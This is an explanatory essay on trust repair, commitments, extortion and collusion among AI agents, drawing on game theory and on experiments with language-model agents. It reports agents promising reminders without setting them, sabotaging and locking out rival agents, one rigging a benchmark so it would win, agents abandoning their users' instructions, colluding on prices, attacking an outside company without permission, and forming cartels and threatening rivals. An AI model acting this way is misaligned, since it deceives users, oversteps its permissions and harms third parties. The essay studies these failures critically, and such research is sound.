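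Giving the open-weight models a scheduler reduced their failures to 14.8%, but they still sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. The researchers tried three remedies, with these changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and can't do later | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
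| Also instruct it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it made the replies honest without setting the missing reminders. In the case of the purchasing agents, A would admit that it can't guarantee the limit. If B needs the guarantee, A's company would have to enforce the limit in code outside the model.

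## Repairing trust after a broken agreement

Trust repair is the return of cooperation, or of reduced checking, after one party has failed or broken an agreement. If purchasing agent A exceeds its limit, penance can restore cooperation between A and agent B, provided that both know the payoffs and what happened. B usually knows less than that, so it has to judge whether A will keep the agreement from now on, and it will probably check A's conduct more often until it is satisfied.

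### Failures of competence and of intent

A may have exceeded its limit because its software retried failed requests, or because its company told it to get the quotes first. Retries would be a failure of competence, because A tried to keep the agreement and couldn't. Following the company's instruction would be a failure of intent, which psychologists call a violation of integrity.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments on how people regain trust after an accusation. An apology, which accepted responsibility and expressed regret, repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity.

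People infer more about someone from one theft than from one poor performance, because they believe that skilled people sometimes perform badly but honest people never steal. An apology confirms guilt in both cases, so it damages trust much more when the guilt concerns honesty.

The same reasoning works for the purchasing agents. Suppose B is 90% confident that A is a good partner, and updates that belief by the rules of probability:

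| | Failure of competence | Failure of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good partner fails in a round | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a bad partner fails in a round | 20% | 10% |
| B's confidence after one failure | 69% | 8% |
| Clean rounds needed to return to 90% | About 8 | About 44 |

Even 44 rounds may be too few after a failure of intent, because a dishonest agent can behave well while B is watching.

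Denial helps only while guilt is in doubt. Kim and colleagues also found that people trusted the accused more after an apology if later evidence showed guilt, and after a denial if it showed innocence. The quotation service's log could supply such evidence within seconds, so A would gain little from a false denial. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that silence is a poor response to both kinds of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

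All of these experiments tested people, who may excuse an occasional failure as a bad day. Doing the same for software may be a mistake, because a retry fault will recur under the same conditions until somebody fixes it. After a failure of competence, A's company therefore has to show that it found the cause and removed it. If the company ordered the breach, there is no fault to fix, so it has to show that breaking the agreement no longer benefits it, for example by putting down a deposit that it would lose if it did so again.

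### What an apology has to cost

A verbal apology is easy to make whether or not it is sincere, so B learns little from it. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes from evolutionary models that an apology works only if it is hard to fake, leaves the apologizer worse off, or both.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, worked out how much it has to cost. They simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. In their main simulations, the game is the reference table with 1 subtracted from every payoff, and it lasts ten rounds on average. It works as follows:

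1. One player proposes that both cooperate in every round, and pays 0.25 to arrange the agreement. If both propose it, they share the cost.
2. In each round, a player may make the opposite move to the one it intended.
3. A player that defects can apologise by paying the other an amount γ. The other forgives it and the agreement continues.
4. If the defector doesn't apologise, it pays a penalty of 4 and the agreement ends. Both players can then do as they like.

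When apologies weren't available, the most successful players proposed an agreement, kept to it and, once it ended, defected for the rest of the game. The threat of this revenge raised cooperation, but a single mistake could still destroy an agreement.

Apologies can save the agreement, but cheap ones invite abuse. Suppose A joins an agreement, defects in every round and apologises every time, while B keeps cooperating and forgiving. On the reference table, they get:

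| Cost of an apology (γ) | A's payoff per round | B's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

A would get 2 by cooperating honestly, so A does better with this trick whenever apologizing reduces its payoff by less than 1, the amount it gains by defecting. In the simulations where apologies were that small, players who used the trick took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. Forgiveness then leaves B worse off than having no agreement.

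Above that price, honest players who apologised for their mistakes and forgave others did best. (The price has to be slightly higher, about 1.19, to beat a cheat who lets others pay for arranging the agreement.) They were most successful when an apology cost between 1 and 4. If it cost too much (about 7 when 10% of moves were mistakes), revenge became the best strategy again, presumably because players who had made a mistake preferred to let the agreement end.

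Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how much to offer as an apology and how much to demand. Players who demanded more than they would offer always did badly, partly because two such players with identical rules would never forgive each other.

The model assumes that players see every breach. If B notices only half of A's breaches, it could charge A less for those that A reports. Suppose A pays 1.2 points for a breach it reports and 3 for a hidden one that B discovers. A then loses an average of 1.5 points by hiding a breach, so it does better to report a mistake. Either way, A loses more on average than the 1 point it gains by flooding the service. Unlike an exit fee, these payments leave the agreement in force.

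### Apologies between language models

Language models apologise readily, but they don't always cooperate afterwards. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

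The researchers told both agents how the last round had supposedly ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, and an apologising agent also wrote a message of up to 30 words. The agents saw each other's responses before choosing their next moves. The researchers collected 8,640 such records. In 480, apologising carried no penalty and the agents knew only about the last round. In another 7,680, apologising still carried no penalty, but the agents also knew about the round before. In the final 480, an agent that apologised could take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation.

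#### Free apologies

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral often apologised even when it was the victim. In 30 trials without the extra history, the researchers told the first Mistral agent that it had cooperated while the second defected. Both agents apologised every time, and then both defected.

Some models were more likely to cooperate after apologising, and others were less likely. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated next in about 73% of cases if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in about 49% of cases if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't.

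An agent that apologises and then cooperates may still not regain its partner's cooperation. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated and then apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. The partners may have doubted the apology, or they may have believed it and seen a chance to exploit the other agent.

#### Apologies with compensation

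No agent paid compensation after it had cooperated. After defecting alone, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average points taken over | Apologiser cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 8 of 8 |
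| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 1 of 30 |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation helps. In its other 22 trials, Gemini apologised without paying and then cooperated every time, but its victim defected in 18 of them. But Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about the trials in which it paid may have led the victim to cooperate. Claude's results showed the reverse pattern, as mutual cooperation followed 9 of its 16 apologies without compensation and only 3 of its 14 apologies with it.

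The size of the payments doesn't explain why they failed for Claude and Mistral. An agent gained 2 points by defecting against a cooperator in two versions of the game and 5 in the third. All four average payments are well above 2, so many of these apologies should have been large enough by the evolutionary model's standard.

Some agents may have misunderstood the game. Claude and Mistral sometimes suggested that both agents choose the defecting option and described this as cooperation. In one trial, Claude took over two of its victim's points, recommended mutual defection and then defected, which looks more like confusion than bad intent.

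The experiment can't show whether a repair lasts, because it ended after one more move. The agents also lost nothing in practice through compensation, which changed the penalties they saw but never counted towards a later payoff. Each model was paired only with itself, so the results don't show how a Mistral agent would respond to a payment from GPT-5.5. The researchers also assigned the breach, so no agent was apologising for something it had chosen to do.

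### How checking falls and rises

An agent can also regain trust by behaving reliably, without apologising. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents spent coins to check a teammate's work. In the game, four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows one part. In every round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check another agent's part, or submit a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape with their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies. If nobody submits one, a randomly chosen agent dies.

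Three of the agents ran on the model Chen was testing. The fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable script | After the script failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
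| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models reduced their checks by about 60–85%. GPT-5.4 mini's reduction was smaller, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether it was statistically significant.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. With a partner that had a clean record, most of the drop in checking came within a few games. When the partner failed in the first game, checking fell gradually over the next ten, and for most models it didn't fall as low as with a partner that had never failed. Sonnet's average level of checking was the same in both cases.

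A failure in the first game delays trust rather than breaking it, so Chen also had the script fail twice after three reliable games. Opus then averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 when the script never failed.

#### Failures close together

Agents stayed suspicious of the script for longer after two failures in a row than after two failures further apart. When the script failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the script's part of the password, compared with 24% when the script failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so the timing mainly affected how the agents distributed them.

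An agent that only counted failures wouldn't make this distinction, and one that gave more weight to recent failures would be more suspicious after failures in games 1 and 5. Chen suggests that agents remember a short account of their partner, and that they are more likely to sum up two failures in a row as "this agent is unreliable".

The evidence for this is stronger for Sonnet than for Opus. The averages for failures in games 1 and 5 include three games in which the script had failed only once, which could explain part of Opus's gap. When the two consecutive failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the script, though that average includes the three games before the first failure.

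#### Whom to check, and how much

After one failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at the script from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. The Claude models kept checking the whole team, so one unreliable agent also somewhat reduced their trust in its reliable teammates.

Agents did worse when they checked too much. GPT-5.1 earned the most in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. When the script sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. But delay carries a very heavy penalty in Chen's game, so the result doesn't imply that agents should check less in settings where waiting is safe.

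Chen had only five runs per model with the reliable script and ten for each schedule of failures, so the differences between models are uncertain. The script also gained nothing from its arithmetic errors, and agents might take much longer to trust a partner that had deceived them for profit.

### Truces between agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic studied a conflict that agents had to settle themselves. In each episode, three copies of a Claude model had up to four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out.

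Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the endings into four types:

- **Force:** one agent shuts the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents give up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement:** the conflict continues until the episode ends.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force, though these figures need confirmation from Anthropic.

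A truce usually began when the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these episodes, they wrote apologies in notes or in the descriptions of their code changes. They also removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. The other agents could check that the code was gone, which made the apologies easier to believe.

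The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes episodes in which one agent first won by force and then restored the others' access before they all agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and let the winner take over. In one case, an agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but the agents were supposed to be working for their users, none of whom had agreed to the contest.

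The agents also started without an agreement, so the experiment is about making peace rather than renewing a broken agreement. The episodes were too short to show whether a truce would last.

### From breach to renewed terms

To repair their agreement, the purchasing agents would have to detect the breach, find its cause, make amends, get through a test period and agree on future terms. The experiments on language models tested parts of this process, but no group of agents went through all of it.

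Chen's agents had to detect failures for themselves, from conflicting answers or a rejected password. Some also worked out which teammate was responsible, but they didn't have to work out why that teammate had failed. Anthropic's agents initially misjudged the cause when they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. None of these experiments tested whether an agent can distinguish a retry fault from an order to cheat, although the right repair depends on which one caused the failure.

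Ufeoshi and colleagues tested amends, but only with points that didn't count. The closest thing to a test period was the run of reliable games after a failure in Chen's experiment. Ten games may be too few to show that a fault is gone. If A's retry fault appears in 5% of rounds and nobody has fixed it, A has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without a breach. B would need 59 clean rounds, or about an hour at one round a minute, to bring that chance below 5%. A's company could provide evidence sooner by running the repaired software on the requests that caused the problem.

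A fixed test period is much less useful after a deliberate breach, because A can wait until it ends before breaching again. B could instead keep checking at random and charge A for any breach it finds. If B checks a fraction f of rounds, the payment has to exceed 1/f to deter A. With a payment of 5, for example, checking one round in four is enough.

Finally, the agents have to agree on how to treat the old breach. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* describes forgiveness as the victim's commitment to stop holding the offence against the offender, who is trusted not to repeat it. The purchasing agents' new terms could specify when B will check less often and when the breach will no longer count against A. They might also allow a few retries above fifty requests a minute, if retries caused the breach. Anthropic's truces show that language models can negotiate new terms after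 a conflict, but A's company should have to approve any terms that give up something it asked A to do.

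## Threats, hasty commitments and collusion

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Purchasing agent B's threat to file a complaint that would take 2 points from each company was not credible, because B would lose by filing. If B's software files the complaint automatically, A has to take the threat seriously. B could use the threat to stop A from flooding the quotation service. It could also demand 1.5 points from A and offer nothing in return, and A would lose less by agreeing than by refusing.

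### The race to commit first

Suppose a supplier has one batch of a scarce part left, and each purchasing agent can claim all of it or offer to share. If both claim it, they get into a bidding war that costs each company 3:

| | B claims | B shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A shares** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm only if the other gives way. If A visibly binds itself to claim the batch, B gets 0 by sharing and −3 by claiming, so B shares and A gets 2. B can do the same to A. But if both bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, neither can back out and each loses 3.

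The risk may still look worth taking. If A thinks B will commit blindly with probability q and will otherwise share, A's expected payoff is 2 − 5q from committing and 1 − q from sharing, so A does better by committing whenever q is below 25%.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that powerful AI systems could fall into this trap. He called agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Each gains by committing before the others do, although all of them would benefit from learning more beforehand. Which agent counts as committing first depends more on what each knows about the other when it commits than on the time at which it commits.

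Even agents that only want to resist bullying could end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish unfair demands but use different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B have 12 points to divide, of which B can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives A 8 and B 4. If A insists on 8 and B on 6, each regards the other's demand as bullying and is committed to punishing it.

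Such fights are fairly rare among people, and Kokotajlo accepted that reputation deters most bullying when the stakes are low. He thought AI systems might be different because they can bind themselves by changing their own code and some may be hard to retaliate against. He wasn't certain this was a big problem.

Making commitments conditional may not be enough to solve this problem, as the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains in a 2026 research agenda. A could bind itself to claim the batch unless B has bound itself to do the same. But if B knows that A will back down, B does best to commit unconditionally. Suppose two agents with conditional commitments both back down and get 1 each. An agent that commits unconditionally then gets 2 against one that commits conditionally, which gets 0, and two agents that commit unconditionally get −3 each.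 These are the payoffs in the table above, so choosing which kind of commitment to make is the same game of chicken.

### Making conflict less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) took a different approach, making conflict less harmful without settling who wins. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however their delegates would have played the original.

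Suppose the two companies tell their agents to stop bidding and send the supplier a note instead, with either "claim" or "share" on it. If both notes say "claim", the companies split the batch. But the agents must choose as if that outcome still cost each company 3:

| Notes | Payoffs the agents must act on | What the companies really get |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A claims, B shares | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
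| A shares, B claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both share | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. An agent that would have won the whole batch still wins it, and a bidding war becomes an even split. The companies don't have to agree on who deserves the batch or predict who will get it. If each agent claims the whole batch a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each company's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

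If the agents acted on the real payoffs, both would always claim. A company whose agent would otherwise have won the whole batch would then get only half, so the change would no longer be safe.

Formally, let Π(Γ) be the outcome the delegates reach in the original game Γ, Π(Γ′) the outcome they reach in the changed game Γ′, and uᵢ the real payoff of player i. Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty,

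uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i.

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

Each company's instructions must apply only if the other company gives matching ones. Otherwise, A's agent could bid while B's agent sent a note. Programs that read each other can enforce this condition. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. If the companies promised not to bid, anyone watching the sale could spot a breach without reading the agents' instructions.

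#### Why players might refuse

Making clashes harmless rewards a company whose agent claims more often. Suppose A's company knows about the notes and switches to an agent that always claims, while B's agent still claims a quarter of the time. A's company then averages 1.75 and B's company averages 0.25, which is less than the 0.75 B's company averaged with bidding wars. If clashes still led to real bidding wars, A's company would gain nothing by switching. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, B's company should therefore take part only if doing so doesn't lead A to demand more. To check that, B's company needs to know what A would have demanded otherwise.

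The companies may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. When both claim the whole batch, giving it to A would be better for both than a bidding war, but B would prefer an even split. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty but point out that a player can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still gain, because in bargaining games like this one the best improvements all remove the conflict.

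A further objection is that an improvement on the default may not be a player's best option. A's company might prefer to commit first and take the whole batch. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do form beliefs about how the others will act. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each player prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. For the scarce batch, that means getting at least 0 instead of −3. The results assume that players don't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do, and the Center considers it an open question how much the results depend on this assumption.

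### Extortion in repeated games

In a repeated game, an agent can extort another without announcing a threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a very long game can force the two average scores to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. On the reference table, an extortionate player A enforces

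s_A − 1 = χ(s_B − 1).

Here s_A and s_B are the average payoffs, 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, A gains three times as much as B from any cooperation between them.

A can enforce this with almost the same strategy that extorts a naive learner, cooperating with probability 5/7 after B cooperates and never after B defects. If B cooperates in a share c of the rounds, A cooperates in 5c/7 of them. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so

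s_A − 1 = 2c − 5c/7 = 9c/7, and s_B − 1 = 2 × 5c/7 − c = 3c/7.

The ratio is 3 for any c above zero, so it doesn't depend on when B cooperates or how many past rounds B remembers. B does best by always cooperating, which gives A about 2.29 a round and B about 1.43.

B can refuse by always defecting. B then earns about 0.43 less a round and A about 1.29 less, so refusing might persuade A to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But if A has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing lowers B's payoff without getting it better terms. Fixing the strategy works like committing first in chicken.

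Like two early committers, two extortioners do badly together. If both use a factor of 3, each player's payoff minus 1 must be three times the other's payoff minus 1. Both differences must therefore be zero, so each player gets 1, as under permanent defection.

Extortion is unstable in large populations, according to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013). When nearly everyone is an extortioner, a player who gives in earns more against them (1.43) than they earn against one another (1). Extortion can persist in very small populations, where doing better than one's direct opponent matters more. Extortioners can also help cooperation get started, because a player gains by cooperating with them but not with players who always defect. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell.

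People sometimes give in to extortion by machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. A company might therefore profit from a purchasing agent that everyone knows won't negotiate, at least until its rivals deploy one too.

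### Collusion at somebody else's expense

Collusion is cooperation that harms a third party. The notes let the two companies avoid a bidding war, but the supplier loses the money it would have made from one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition counts only the players' payoffs, so the arrangement qualifies as a safe Pareto improvement however much the supplier loses.

The reference table can also describe two sellers, if "cooperate" means keeping the price high. The folk theorem applies to their agreement too, and readable programs could enforce it in a single round.

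Sellers' software can learn to collude by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated markets in which Q-learning algorithms set prices against one another. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but it was still substantial with three or four.

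High prices alone don't prove collusion, because algorithms may have failed to learn the most profitable price. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study in which algorithms with no memory of past actions, and so no way to punish a rival, kept prices even higher than those with memory. Their own algorithms did punish a rival that undercut them, with prices falling for a limited time and then gradually returning to the earlier level. Learning this behavior typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much sooner.

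Language models can begin colluding within a few rounds. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war would hurt everybody's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices exactly by reading a public listings board.

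Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence is much stronger for the private channel. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost, or whether agents punished a seller that undercut them.

The difference between the two cases also matters in law. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Messages that fix a minimum price look like an explicit agreement, but matching a public price usually doesn't. More recent action has focused on pricing software that competitors share. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that it helped landlords use confidential data to align their rents. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts using shared pricing algorithms to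 restrain trade. Neither the lawsuit nor the law clearly covers separately run agents that match prices they can all see.

Agents can also collude on more than price. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how AI agents being tested in July 2026 cooperated without permission to attack an outside company.

### Design choices that might help

Platforms and developers could make hasty commitments less dangerous without affecting useful ones much. A platform could publish each commitment and let it take effect only after a waiting period, during which either agent could withdraw. This would prevent many accidental clashes, though an agent might still refuse to withdraw, hoping the other would. Developers could also test their models for rashness. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for cases where models recommend irreversible commitments without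 considering safer alternatives.

Restricting communication is a cruder measure. It didn't stop Anthropic's agents from matching prices, and in another Anthropic experiment, agents that couldn't coordinate overwhelmed a shared system with requests. A channel that auditors can read would preserve useful coordination and leave evidence of any price-fixing, as long as the agents didn't hide their meaning.

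Training also affects whether agents make threats and collude, but it involves trade-offs. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run businesses, it formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but an agent without it may be easier to exploit. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them too ready to go along with a group.

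None of these measures identifies which agreements are harmful, and there is a simple argument that no mechanism can do so from the players' payoffs alone. On the reference table, cooperation raises the players' total from 2 to 4, whether they are buyers limiting their requests or sellers keeping prices up. Suppose the buyers' restraint costs outsiders nothing, while the sellers' high prices cost customers 5:

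| | Players' total if both cooperate | Outsiders | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers limit requests | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sellers keep prices high | 4 | −5 | −1 |

A mechanism that receives only the players' actions and payoffs gets the same information in both cases, so it must support both agreements or neither. A mediator could distinguish them if it also counted the customers' losses. But someone would have to estimate those losses, and the customers would have reason to overstate them and the sellers to understate them.

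Somebody must also decide whose losses count, because an agreement can benefit its parties and harm an outsider. The supplier loses money when two buyers agree to avoid a bidding war, and a rival loses business when two companies work together to make a better product. A competition authority might object to the first agreement but welcome the second.
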